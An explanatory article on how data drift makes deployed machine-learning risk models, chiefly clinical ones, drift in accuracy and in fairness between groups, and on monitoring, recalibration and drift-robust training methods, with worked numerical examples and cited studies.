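# Monitoring, retraining and repeated bias mitigation for deployed machine-learning models under data drift

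## Data drift, group fairness and bias mitigation explained

A machine-learning model that scores people or property is a rule that its developers fit to past records and apply to new ones. Hospitals use such models to find patients at risk, and tax assessors use them to value homes. *Data drift* is any change over time in the data a deployed model receives, or in how those data relate to the outcome it predicts. Drift can lower accuracy for everyone, or for one group more than another. For example, a model that worked equally well for men and women at release may no longer do so a year later, even though the model itself hasn't changed. The main remedies are monitoring, retraining on newer data, and bias mitigation, which means changes meant to reduce such gaps between groups.

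### One model from training to use

Vanderbilt University Medical Center, a hospital system in Tennessee, runs a model that estimates an adult patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021) describe how they built and tested it in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*. They fitted a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, to records from before 2017 covering 3,250 confirmed suicide attempts and 12,695 adults with no such history. The model used age, sex, race, diagnoses, medication, past visits and the deprivation of the patient's home area. On those records, it gave a person who had attempted suicide a higher score than a person who had not about 90% of the time.

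In June 2019 the hospital began running the model on live visits without alerting clinicians. The software computed a score whenever a patient registered. Over 296 days it produced 115,905 predictions for 77,973 patients, and the 90% fell to about 80%. The scores were also inaccurate as probabilities. The team had expected this, because one person in five in the training sample had attempted suicide, while the live hospital recorded roughly one attempt for every 900 predictions. They used the first five months of outcomes to rescale the scores, a step called recalibration that does not change the model itself. In the next five months, the mismatch between scores and outcomes was no longer statistically detectable.

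Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed the same model from December 2019 to January 2022. They tracked the number needed to screen, which is how many flagged patients staff would have to assess to find one who later has suicidal thoughts or attempts suicide. In the first year the monthly median was 19. In February 2021 the figure jumped to a median of 136 because the hospital had begun applying the unchanged model to a much broader population. Within the original population the median was still 22, so anyone monitoring only the overall figure would have wrongly concluded that the model had stopped working properly.

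### Kinds of drift

X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome. P(X) is the distribution of the inputs, P(Y) is the share of people with the outcome, and P(Y|X) is the probability of the outcome for a person with given inputs.

In *covariate shift*, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of car-detection software trained only on pictures from sunny days. Snow changes how the pictures look, but not what counts as a car. The Vanderbilt jump looks mostly like covariate shift, because the hospital changed which patients it scored.

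In *prevalence shift*, P(Y) changes while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, P(X|Y), stays the same. Suppose 80% of people with influenza have a fever, as do 10% of people without it. In a winter week when 20% of patients have influenza, a patient with a fever has a 67% probability of having it. In a summer week when 2% have influenza, that probability falls to 14%. A model fitted to winter data would therefore badly overstate the risk for patients with a fever in summer.

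*Concept drift* is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. Barboza and colleagues give the example of patients who develop resistance to a drug, so that the old dose no longer has the same effect. P(Y|X) changes in this example, but it also changed in the influenza example, a complication that Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020) note in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*. Concept drift differs from prevalence shift in that the distribution of inputs among people with the outcome also changes.

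Researchers use the terms for drift inconsistently. Barboza and colleagues, like much of the literature, use "concept drift" for any change in the data. *Active learning for data streams* (2023) gives seasonal influenza as an example of covariate shift. If the season changes how many people are ill but not what the illness looks like, "prevalence shift" is the better term. The distinction matters because correct risk scores stay correct under covariate shift but need adjusting under prevalence shift.

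Drift also differs in pace. A sudden change arrives between one batch of data and the next, as at Vanderbilt in February 2021. In a gradual change, the old and new patterns overlap for a while as the old one grows rarer. Souza and colleagues call change that passes through many intermediate states incremental. Seasonal change goes away and comes back. Rates of *C. difficile*, a gut infection that patients catch in hospital, vary with the season, so *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) compared the month-by-month performance of a University of Michigan model that predicts it.

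The pace of drift matters because detecting it requires choosing a window of recent data to examine. A one-year window hides seasonal changes by mixing winter with summer, while a one-week window may include too few people to reveal any drift. Not every change in clinical practice shows up in the data. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports that a change in the number of D-dimer blood tests shifted the data at one hospital in 2018, whereas two others switched to a more sensitive troponin test in 2015 with no detectable shift.

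### Measuring a gap between groups

The *group gap* is the difference in a performance measure between groups defined by a sensitive attribute such as sex, race or age. In the invented counts below, half of group A and a fifth of group B have the outcome.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Flagged, with the outcome | 400 | 160 | |
| Flagged, without it | 100 | 160 | |
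| Not flagged, with the outcome | 100 | 40 | |
| Not flagged, without it | 400 | 640 | |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% | 18 points |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Precision | 80% | 50% | 30 points |

The selection rate is the share of the whole group that the model flags (500 of 1,000 in group A, and 320 of 1,000 in group B). The true-positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it flags (400 of 500, and 160 of 200), and the false-positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom it flags (100 of 500, and 160 of 800). Precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome (400 of 500, and 160 of 320). If the model had missed another 20 people with the outcome in group B, the true-positive rate there would be 70%, 10 percentage points lower than in group A.

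*Calibration* concerns the scores behind the flags. Suppose the model gives everyone it flags a risk of 68% and everyone else 12%. Those scores are right for the two groups combined, since 560 of the 820 flagged people have the outcome, as do 140 of the other 1,180. They are wrong for each group separately, because 80% of flagged people in group A have the outcome and only 50% in group B. The model therefore understates risk for flagged people in group A and overstates it for those in group B.

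Whether this model is fair depends on the criterion. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) sets out the usual ones. The model exactly satisfies equalised odds (equal true-positive and false-positive rates), but it fails demographic parity (equal selection rates) and predictive parity (equal precision).

No amount of tuning will make it pass everything, and the reason is arithmetic. The odds that a flagged person has the outcome equal the odds in the group as a whole multiplied by the true-positive rate over the false-positive rate:

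precision / (1 − precision) = [P(Y) / (1 − P(Y))] × (true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

In group A the odds start at 1 to 1, and multiplying by 80/20 gives 4 to 1, or 80%. In group B they start at 1 to 4 and end at 1 to 1, or 50%. Raising group B to 80% without missing more people would require a false-positive rate of 5%, 15 points below group A's. If error rates are equal, selection rates also differ whenever outcome rates differ, unless the model is no better than chance. More generally, when groups have different outcome rates, a model cannot have both equal error rates and equal calibration, apart from special cases such as error-free prediction. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, traces this result to independent proofs by Kleinberg and co-authors and by Chouldechova, prompted by a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending.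 *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* rightly calls choosing between these criteria a policy decision, since the harms of a missed patient and a false alarm differ between critical-care triage and routine screening.

The Vanderbilt model shows how hard it is to interpret a single gap between groups. In the highest-risk tier of the silent run, Walsh and colleagues found that the number needed to screen for suicide attempts was 373 for White patients and 176 for Black patients. This number is one divided by precision, so precision was about twice as high for Black patients. Recorded attempts were somewhat more common among Black patients (18 out of 12,620, against 64 out of 60,586 White patients), which explains only some of the difference. Eighteen people is also a small sample to draw conclusions from, and precision doesn't show which patients the model misses.

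### Where bias mitigation acts

Developers can intervene in the data, the training or the outputs. A common change to the data is to weight people differently before fitting the model. In the table above, 35% of the 2,000 people have the outcome. If each person with the outcome counts as 0.7 of a person in group A and 1.75 in group B, with corresponding weights for everyone else, both groups enter training with an outcome rate of 35%. Any learning algorithm can use the weighted data, but Ferrara warns that altering data can destroy real patterns that were useful for prediction.

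During training, developers can add a penalty for unfairness to the quantity that the algorithm minimises. *FEAMOE* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2022) starts with a penalty for inaccuracy alone, then adds penalties for gaps between groups and raises their weight gradually so that they do not outweigh accuracy early on. Mitigating bias during training tends to give the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but it ties the method to one type of model.

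Adjusting a model's outputs does not require changing the fitted model, so this approach suits products whose internals the user cannot modify. The standard example is setting a separate threshold for each group. Lowering group B's threshold until the model flags 500 people there would equalise the selection rates. It would also cut precision in group B from 50% to at most 40%, because only 200 people in that group have the outcome.

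### The term "fairness drift"

Each group gap described so far is measured at a single point in time. *Fairness drift* is a change in a group gap after deployment. The earliest definition of the term seems to be "differential performance drift across subpopulations", from a 2022 commentary by Davis, Walsh and Matheny. The idea is a little older. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021), a paper on a commercial monitoring service, has a section on detecting drift in fairness statistics, and *FairCanary* (2021) treats predictions that diverge between two groups over time as a sign of unfairness. A month after the commentary, Sharma and colleagues described drift in fairness measures on US mortgage data and called the subject largely unexplored.

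Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used the term "fairness drift" in the full title of *Emerging algorithmic bias*, which measured it in surgical-risk models for US veterans. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, credits that paper with introducing the term. Liu studied property assessment and found that market changes sometimes narrowed an unfair gap while assessed values stayed the same, so "drift" does not necessarily mean that fairness gets worse.

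### The maintenance cycle and four views of it

Maintaining a deployed model is a repeated cycle of measuring, detecting, diagnosing, changing, checking and releasing. The 2025 study by Davis and colleagues automated much of this cycle. They measured calibration with a curve that they adjusted slightly after each new outcome. To detect drift, they used Adwin, which compares older and newer stretches of recent data and raises an alarm when errors have grown by more than chance would explain. They then used a statistical test to choose an update, with options ranging from leaving the model alone, through shifting all scores by a constant, to reshaping the whole curve, preferring the mildest option that helped.

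Diagnosing the cause of a performance drop is harder to automate. The Michigan infection model did slightly worse in its first year on live data than in the year before. Its chance of ranking a patient who caught the infection above one who did not fell from 77.8% to 76.7%, and the average squared error of its risk scores rose from 0.163 to 0.189. Ötles and colleagues traced most of the loss to differences in how the live system and the research database that had supplied the training data extracted and processed hospital records, even though a pandemic was under way and could have changed the patients or their care. Retraining on more of the research database would not have fixed this mismatch.

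The new version is checked against the old one on recent data before release, and somebody has to tell users about the change afterwards. One surgical risk calculator uses an on-screen banner. In the loop that Davis and colleagues built, as in common practice, the alarm and the choice of update both relied on figures for the whole population, which can stay steady on average while a gap opens between groups.

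Opinions differ on how to keep a deployed model fair as its data drifts. Some would train the model from the outset to stay fair under the changes they expect. Others doubt that anyone can foresee those changes, and would continuously monitor the gaps between groups and act when one changes. Advocates of regular retraining expect a model fitted to current data to serve every group better than an outdated one. Still others argue that newer data can carry the old bias or a new one, so whoever updates a model must repeat the bias mitigation each time.

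## How a model becomes unfair while it stays the same

A frozen model always gives the same inputs the same score, but its true-positive rate or precision for a group also depends on who is in the group, what inputs they have and what happens to them afterwards. When any of this changes for one group and not for another, the gap in either metric between the groups can change too. This can happen in four main ways: one group's inputs can move into a range where the model is inaccurate, the outcome can become rarer or more common in one group, the relation between inputs and outcome can change in one group only, or the groups' shares of the population can change.

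### Inputs for which the model is inaccurate

Most models are more accurate for some people than for others, often because the training data included more people like them. Suppose a hospital's model is wrong about 5% of patients under 80 and 25% of older ones, who were rare in its training data. If a tenth of patients of each sex are over 80, the error rate is 7% for both sexes. Then the hospital starts admitting residents of a nearby nursing home, most of them women, and half of its female patients are now over 80. The error rate for women rises to 15%. The relation between inputs and outcome hasn't changed, so this is covariate shift in one group. A new sensor that gives different readings for some users can have a similar effect, as can a feedback loop in which loan applicants change their behaviour to suit the model.

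Chen, Raab and colleagues, in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022), worked out how far covariate shift can move the gap in selection rates. For each group, they take the ratio between the new and the old frequency of every input, and compute the variance V of that ratio in the old data. V is zero if nothing has changed. If β is the group's old selection rate, then

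new gap ≤ old gap + the sum over groups of √(β(1 − β)V)

If V is 0.04 in one group and zero in the other, the gap in selection rates can grow by up to 10 percentage points if the first group's selection rate was 50%, but by only 4.4 points if it was 5%. Groups with selection rates near 50% are therefore the most exposed. The actual change may be much smaller. To show how accuracy can fall while the gap grows, Chen and colleagues trained income classifiers on 2014 census data from five US states and reused them on 2018 data.

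The gap can widen even if every score is correct, because any model will misclassify about half of the people whose true risk is 50%, and a group with more of them will have more errors. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that when groups differ only in their inputs, the best possible model is calibrated for every group but generally has unequal true-positive and false-positive rates. The paper suggests reweighting the people in one group so that their inputs match another group's before comparing performance. In the hospital example, reweighting the women so that over-80s count for one tenth of them, as they do among men, would bring the women's error rate back to 7%. This would identify age as the cause, but the model would still be wrong about 15% of the women it actually scores.

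Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, found large differences between patient groups in the performance of a model that predicts death within two weeks on general medical wards in Toronto. They measured how well the model ranked patients who died above those who survived, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. After one hospital changed how often it ordered BNP, a blood test for heart failure, this score fell by 0.23 for patients with mental and neurodevelopmental disorders and by 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system. After a change in the number of D-dimer tests, which help to rule out blood clots, it fell by 0.16 for patients with digestive diseases and by 0.09 for those with circulatory diseases. Some of these groups were small, and the share of patients who died sometimes changed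 at the same time, so the changes in testing may not explain the whole drop.

### An outcome that becomes rarer in one group

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, give two everyday reasons why the prevalence of a disease might change in only one group. A new contraceptive pill affects women but not men, and new diagnostic criteria may fit one group better than the old ones did. New criteria can also include milder cases, which changes the typical patient as well as the number of patients.

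In the simplest case, only prevalence changes. In the invented example below, groups A and B both start with a prevalence of 20%, and the model has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% in each. Prevalence then falls to 10% in group B.

| | Group A (and group B before) | Group B after |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with the outcome | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged, with the outcome | 160 | 80 |
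| Flagged, without it | 80 | 90 |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Selection rate | 24% | 17% |
| Precision | 67% | 47% |
| Share of predictions that are wrong | 12% | 11% |

The selection rate changes because it is an average of the two rates above it in the table, weighted by prevalence:

selection rate = P(Y) × true-positive rate + (1 − P(Y)) × false-positive rate

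Every 10-point fall in prevalence lowers the selection rate by 7 points here. Precision follows the odds rule from the previous section. The odds of the outcome among people the model selects are 8 times the odds in their whole group (80% divided by 10%), so they are 2 to 1 instead of 1 to 4 in group A, and 8 to 9 instead of 1 to 9 in group B. When the outcome is rare, precision falls almost in proportion to prevalence. If prevalence dropped from 2% to 1%, precision would drop from 14% to 7.5%.

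Whether the model has become unfair to group B depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to an invasive test, more than half of the people tested in group B now have the test unnecessarily, compared with a third in group A. If it leads to a helpful service, group B receives less of it but also has fewer people who need it. The overall error rate in group B has fallen, so anyone monitoring only accuracy would conclude that the model had improved for that group.

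### What stays equal when prevalence changes

Asiaee and Aryan proved in February 2026 that the pattern in the table is general. They call this kind of drift group-conditional prior probability shift. Writing A for the group, their assumption is that

P(X | Y, A) is the same before and after the change

while P(Y | A), the prevalence within each group, may change by any amount. This is prevalence shift taking place separately within each group. The groups' shares of the population may change as well.

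A frozen model computes its score from the inputs, and possibly the group. If people with the outcome in group B have the same mix of inputs as before, they also have the same mix of scores, so the share above the threshold, which is the true-positive rate, doesn't change. The same reasoning applies to people without the outcome and the false-positive rate. A model that satisfies equalised odds at release therefore continues to do so however prevalence changes, and a model with unequal error rates keeps the same inequality.

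Chen and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that gaps in error rates don't change under this assumption. Parikh and colleagues apply the idea to a model's internal representation, the intermediate numbers it computes from the inputs. If these numbers have the same distribution in every group among people with the same outcome, that remains true when prevalence changes, whereas distributions that match only for each group as a whole can start to differ.

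Demographic parity and predictive parity are not protected in this way, since selection rates and precision both depend on prevalence. Asiaee and Aryan show that a model that is better than chance in both groups can have equal selection rates before and after a shift only if

change in P(Y | A = a) × (TPR − FPR in group a) = change in P(Y | A = b) × (TPR − FPR in group b)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. If the error rates are equal, prevalence must change by the same number of percentage points in both groups. A remark in the paper gives equal proportional changes as the exception, but in general that doesn't satisfy the theorem. Equal precision is at least as fragile, unless the ratio of the true-positive to the false-positive rate is the same in both groups. Even then, it survives only if the odds of the outcome change by the same factor in each group.

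### Correcting the scores for a new prevalence

Asiaee and Aryan propose a correction for developers who must keep selection rates equal, perhaps because the law requires it. The correction needs no new outcome data. It starts by estimating the new prevalence in each group. One method uses the model's known true and false positive rates. In the table, these are 80% and 10%, and the model flags 17% of group B, so the prevalence must be (17 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 10%. Another method corrects the scores using a first guess at the prevalence, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the guess barely changes.

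The method then corrects each person's score by multiplying its odds by the new odds of the outcome in their group divided by the old odds. In group B, the odds have fallen from 1/4 to 1/9, so the multiplier is 4/9. A score of 50% becomes 31%, and a score of 80% becomes 64%. If the old scores were calibrated within the group and the assumption holds, the corrected scores are calibrated too. Finally, the method sets a separate threshold for each group so that the model flags the same share of each, using the share that gives the lowest estimated error.

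Asiaee and Aryan tested this on simulated data in which the prevalences of two groups, 30% and 50%, swapped. Without any correction, the gap in selection rates was 10.6 percentage points. The full method cut it to 2.0 points, but resetting the thresholds without correcting the scores did nearly as well, at 2.3 points. Accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.0%. The gap in precision grew from 14 to 23 points, and the combined gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates grew from 3 to 15 points. The method brought selection rates closer together, as intended, but worsened the other two fairness measures. That may be acceptable where equal selection is a legal duty, but calling it a restoration of fairness in general would be misleading.

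More seriously, the correction relies on an assumption that is hard to check without outcomes. Suppose prevalence in group B stayed at 20% but the true-positive rate fell to 45%. The model would again flag 17% of the group (9% with the outcome and 8% without it). Someone using the error-rate method would conclude that the disease had become half as common and scale the scores down, even though the model was missing more than half of the patients who had it. The published tests can't measure how often this would happen, because Asiaee and Aryan built the simulated data and resampled the census data so that the assumption held.

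### Two cases from medicine

A COVID-19 model matches the theory fairly closely. In *Assessment of the Performance Consistency of an Adverse Outcome Prediction Tool*, Castro, McCoy and Perlis (2021) took a model they had fitted to first-wave hospital patients in Massachusetts and applied it, unchanged, to 2,892 later patients. The death rate had fallen from 11.1% to 5.8%. The model ranked patients almost as well as before (0.83, down from 0.85, on the same scale as the Toronto study), but its precision roughly halved, to 22%.

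The figures for separate groups show a gap opening in precision. In the original test data, 13% of Black patients and 14% of White patients died, and precision was 41% for both. Mortality then fell to 3% among Black patients and 7% among White patients, and precision fell to 16% and 23%. If only mortality had changed, the odds rule would have predicted precision of about 13% and 25%, so the change in mortality accounts for most of the fall. It doesn't account for all of it, because the false-positive rate would then have stayed the same in both groups. Instead, it fell from 16% to 12% for Black patients and rose from 14% to 18% for White patients. The later figures for Black patients are also based on only 11 deaths.

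*Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* reports that a model for predicting prolonged opioid use ranked patients less accurately when researchers applied it to US veterans, among whom prolonged use was more common. Disparities between subgroups also grew. The model lost more accuracy for patients with depression than for the whole cohort, and it underestimated their risk. The paper attributes the problem partly to the higher prevalence. But a change in prevalence alone would not have changed how well the model ranked patients within each subgroup, so the veterans must have differed in other ways too. This was a move to a new population rather than drift over time, but the same reasoning applies to drift.

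### A relation that changes in one group only

*Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia and de Alfaro, 2024) gives an example from US census data. A model predicts whether people have a high income, and it is almost always right about women under 36 in private-sector jobs, who make up about a tenth of the population. Then the gender pay gap narrows and more of these women earn high salaries. Their ages, jobs and education haven't changed, so the model makes the same predictions as before, but many of them are now wrong.

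Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 out of 1,000 such women have a high income, and that the model flags 50 women, 40 of them correctly. The true-positive rate is 80%. If pay rises give another 100 of the unflagged women a high income, the model still flags the same 50 people, and the true-positive rate drops to 27% (40 of 150). The selection rate is still 5% and precision is still 80%. This is almost the reverse of the prevalence example, where error rates stayed the same while selection rates and precision changed. A developer who expects prevalence to change might sensibly prefer equalised odds, but that criterion doesn't protect against the kind of change described here.

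Pfohl and colleagues attribute such differences between groups to an unrecorded factor that influences the outcome and is more common in one group than another. Here the factor would be employers' pay policies. A model with sex among its inputs could learn a separate relation for women, but a frozen model would keep applying the relation it learned before the pay rises. Property assessment has the same problem when prices rise faster in some neighbourhoods than in others and the assessed values are not updated.

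No check on the inputs and scores can detect a pure change of this kind, because they look exactly as they did before. Detecting it requires finding out what these women actually earn. In the Toronto case, by contrast, the change in testing was visible in the data before anyone knew which patients would die.

### Groups that grow or shrink

If only the groups' shares of the population change, each group's own rates stay fixed and so does the gap between them. What changes is the overall rate. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, give the example of a model that flags 80% of one group and 40% of another. If π is the second group's share of the population, then

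overall selection rate = 0.8 − 0.4π

The overall selection rate falls in a straight line from 80% to 40% as the second group's share grows from 0% to 100%, and the steepness of the line is the gap between the two groups' rates. Taturyan and colleagues therefore define a model as satisfying demographic parity exactly when its overall selection rate doesn't depend on the mix of groups. The same holds for equal true-positive rates if π is the second group's share of the people with the outcome.

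They also call changes in group shares the primary driver of bias in deployment. That seems too strong, since under their own assumptions such a change does not affect the gap between groups. It does change how many people are in the group the model serves less well, and therefore the total harm. The effect on overall performance can be very small. In the surgical data that Davis and colleagues studied, women's share of operations rose from 7.6% in 2013 to 11.5% in 2023, and the model that predicts death was initially 12.5 points more accurate for women than for men. If that gap had stayed constant, the increase in women's share would have raised overall accuracy by only half a point over the ten years.

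Changing shares can affect the gap itself in two situations. The first is when the mix within a group changes. In the hospital example at the start of this section, the error rate for women rose because the share of over-80s among them grew. The second is when a hospital flags a fixed share of patients, such as the 5% with the highest scores, instead of everyone above a fixed score. If a high-scoring group grows, the cutoff rises for everyone, and the true-positive rate may fall more in one group than in another.

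### Why averages hide a failing group

Suppose a model's error rate is 10% for everyone, and then rises to 30% in a group that makes up a tenth of the population. The overall error rate is now

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%

Errors in that group have tripled, but the overall error rate has risen by only 2 points, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary fluctuation. If the error rate for everyone else fell to 7.8% at the same time, the overall rate would not change. Reporting men and women separately does not always help, because an average over all women can also hide a change among young women.

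Giobergia and de Alfaro tested how much this matters for drift detectors. They imitated concept drift in the census data by reversing the recorded outcomes in one randomly chosen subgroup, then applied seven standard detectors to the overall results. The detectors were nearly perfect when the subgroup made up at least a tenth of the population, but they often missed changes in smaller subgroups. Across subgroups of all sizes, Adwin, the detector that Davis and colleagues used, missed 45% of the changes. Giobergia and de Alfaro's own method, which tests each subgroup separately, missed 15%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.6%. Reversing outcomes is a crude imitation of real drift, but the same arithmetic would dilute real changes in a small subgroup too.

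### When a smaller gap is not an improvement

A gap between groups can close because the worse-served group catches up or because the better-served group falls back. If the true-positive rate is 90% in one group and 80% in another, and the first group's rate falls to 80%, the gap disappears. Neither group has gained, and the model now misses 10 more of every 100 people in the first group who have the outcome. Researchers call this levelling down. Parikh and colleagues warn that it can also happen when developers force error rates to be equal during training.

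Davis and colleagues found a gap narrowing in this way in a model that predicts pneumonia after surgery. They fitted the model to operations from 2013 and tracked its performance through 2023 without updating it. Its calibration stayed about the same for women and got worse for men, so the difference between the sexes shrank. A dashboard that showed only the gap would have made this look like progress. The same model became less accurate for both Black and White patients, but more so for Black patients, so that gap grew. In the model for unplanned readmission, accuracy declined about equally for both groups, so the gap stayed stable. The study was exploratory and tested many trends, though it used a stricter significance threshold than usual.

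Even deciding which group a model serves better can be difficult. At the start, the pneumonia model was 9 points more accurate for women than for men, and that gap widened over the decade while the calibration gap narrowed. Yet its true-positive rate was 18 points lower for women, with a wide margin of error. Pneumonia was less common among women, and a model that seldom flags people in a low-risk group will be right about most of them but miss many of those who fall ill.

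## The case for training fairness that survives a shift

Fixing a model only after monitoring raises an alarm is too late for some people. Suppose 50 people in a group have the outcome each month, and the model's true-positive rate for that group falls from 80% to 60%. If staff take six months to notice, the model will have missed 60 people it would have flagged before the drop, and repairing it later can't help them. Supporters of robust training therefore want developers to deal with shifts before release.

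Their argument works best for changes that somebody can foresee. Vanderbilt's suicide-risk model, for example, began scoring a much broader population because the hospital had decided to extend it, and women's share of veterans' operations rose slowly for ten years. In both cases, a developer could have named a plausible range for the change, though not the exact figures, and checked that the gaps between groups stayed small throughout it. Testing on past data alone cannot assure users that the gaps will stay small after such a change.

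### Guarantees over a range of populations

Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, designed a family of algorithms called Shifty for changes in who makes up the population. Let T be a demographic category, such as an age band. They assume that

P(X, Y, A | T) is the same before and after the change

while P(T), the share of people in each category, may change. T need not be the sensitive attribute. A developer might compare men with women, for example, while allowing for a change in the age mix.

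The developer sets a limit on the gap, a tolerated risk of breaking it, and either the expected new shares or a range for each one. Shifty then splits the data in two. It uses the first part to search for an accurate model that looks likely to pass a fairness test, and the second part to run the test. To do this, it reweights the records in the second part to imitate the population mixes in the range, looks for the mix with the largest gap, and adds a margin for sampling error. Shifty returns the model if the result is within the limit, and "No Solution Found" otherwise. With a tolerated risk of 5%, the chance that it returns a model that breaks the limit after a shift within the range is at most 5%.

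The hospital model in the earlier example is wrong about 5% of patients under 80 and 25% of older ones. If over-80s might make up from 10% to 50% of the women but stay at 10% of the men, the gap in error rates could reach 8 percentage points, so the model would fail a limit of 5 points. It would pass if the range ended at 30%, where the gap is 4 points, provided that the margin for sampling error was less than a point. The developer would also have to define the categories by age and sex together. If the categories used age alone, the guarantee would depend on women's share of the over-80s staying the same, but the new patients from the nursing home were mostly women.

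Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, reran the experiments on a Brazilian data set and on US census records, and their results supported the guarantee. Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), in *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of “Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift”*, used the journal's label for an unsuccessful replication, so the replication evidence is mixed.

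Taturyan and colleagues developed a method for handling changes in the shares of the sensitive groups. Under their assumptions, such changes don't alter the gap, so the method mainly adds a guarantee about the overall selection rate, which should stay near a chosen target whatever the mix of groups. That would matter to a clinic with a fixed number of appointments. The method draws many possible group shares at random, reweights the training data to match each one, and fits a model to each version. It then blends the models' predictions, choosing the blend with the lowest estimated error among those whose selection rate stays close enough to the target on average.

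The guarantee is weakest at the ends of the range. Suppose every share in the range is equally likely and the developer permits a typical (root-mean-square) deviation of 2 points from the target. Ignoring sampling error, the theorem guarantees a selection rate within 2 points of the target in the middle of the range, but only within about 5.5 points at either end. Taturyan and colleagues trained models on Californian census data and tested them on 11 other states with different racial mixes. In every state, their method's selection rate stayed closer to the target than any competing method's. It still varied somewhat, because states differ in more than their racial mix.

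### A ceiling on how far a gap can grow

The bounds that Chen and colleagues derived apply to any model, including one whose developer never thought about drift. They treat the future as an opponent who may choose the worst possible data within a stated distance of the old data. If the gap can grow by at most L for each unit of shift, and the shift is at most B, then the gap can grow by at most L × B. Their bound for covariate shift, given in the previous section, measures the shift by how much the frequencies of the inputs change. For prevalence shift, B is the largest change in prevalence that the developer expects in a group, and with two groups

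new gap in selection rates ≤ old gap + the sum over groups of B × |TPR − FPR|

If the true-positive rate is 80% and the false-positive rate is 10% in both groups, and prevalence can shift by up to 5 points in each, the gap between the groups' positive-prediction rates can grow by up to 7 points, 3.5 from each group. The full increase occurs only if prevalence rises by 5 points in one group and falls by 5 in the other.

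The gap in selection rates can therefore grow more under prevalence shift when a model is more accurate. With a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 30%, the gap could grow by only 3 points, and it wouldn't change at all if the model flagged people at random. Chen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and transferable fairness. The trade-off doesn't apply to gaps in error rates, which don't change under prevalence shift.

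They checked the bounds on 1.6 million US census records from 2014 to 2018. The models predicted whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the comparison was between women and men. Changes within a state over time looked mostly like prevalence shift, while differences between states looked mostly like covariate shift. When they reused 2014 models on 2018 data, the bound was higher than the actual growth in the gap but of the same order of magnitude, close enough to be informative. When they moved models between states, the bound for selection rates was useful only at some thresholds.

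A developer can compute the ceiling before release and reject a model whose ceiling is too high. But someone has to supply B, and the developer cannot simply add the two bounds when prevalence and inputs change at once.

### Resampling to match the expected link between group and outcome

Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, start from the difference in prevalence between groups a and b:

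c = P(Y = 1 | A = a) − P(Y = 1 | A = b)

While overall prevalence and the groups' shares stay the same, c is proportional to the ordinary correlation coefficient between group and outcome. A *correlation shift* is a change in that coefficient between the training data and the deployment data.

The size of c limits how fair a useful model can be. Roh and colleagues prove that if the gap in selection rates and the gaps in error rates are all no larger than ε, then

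c × |TPR − FPR| ≤ 2ε

In the first table of this subject's introduction, half of group A and a fifth of group B had the outcome, so c was 30 points. The true-positive rate was 80% and the false-positive rate was 20%. The left side is therefore 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18, so at least one gap must be 9 points or more. If c fell to 10 points, a model with the same error rates could in principle keep every gap to 3 points. A developer who trains for fairness on the old data will choose a compromise suited to the old c, and may give up accuracy without getting the fairness that the new data would allow.

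Their remedy is to change the training data before applying any existing method that penalises unfairness during training. They first estimate the new c, either from a sample of recent records that include group and outcome or from a forecast. An optimiser then looks for new shares of the four combinations of group and outcome. The shares must produce the new c, keep overall prevalence and group sizes close to their old values, and otherwise differ as little as possible from the old shares. Finally, they draw a new training sample in those proportions.

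Suppose c is expected to halve from 30 to 15 points in the example, while the groups remain equal in size and overall prevalence stays at 35%. Prevalence must then be 42.5% in group A and 27.5% in group B. People in group A get a weight of 0.85 if they have the outcome and 1.15 if they don't, and the weights in group B are 1.38 and 0.91. Ordinary reweighting would instead give both groups a prevalence of 35%, which removes a link between group and outcome that will still exist in deployment.

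Unlike Shifty, this method gives no guarantee about the gap in deployment. It works best if the inputs don't change, and the evidence for it is mostly experimental. In one test, Roh and colleagues halved c in data from COMPAS, the reoffending tool, and measured how far the selection rates for men and women each lay from the overall rate. Resampling reduced the larger distance from 3.8 to 2.7 points when combined with FairBatch, a training method that adjusts how often each group appears. When they aimed for both equal selection rates and equal error rates, the largest disparity fell from 18.7 to 13.0 points with FairBatch but rose from 11.1 to 11.7 with another method. Several of the smaller differences were within the variation between runs.

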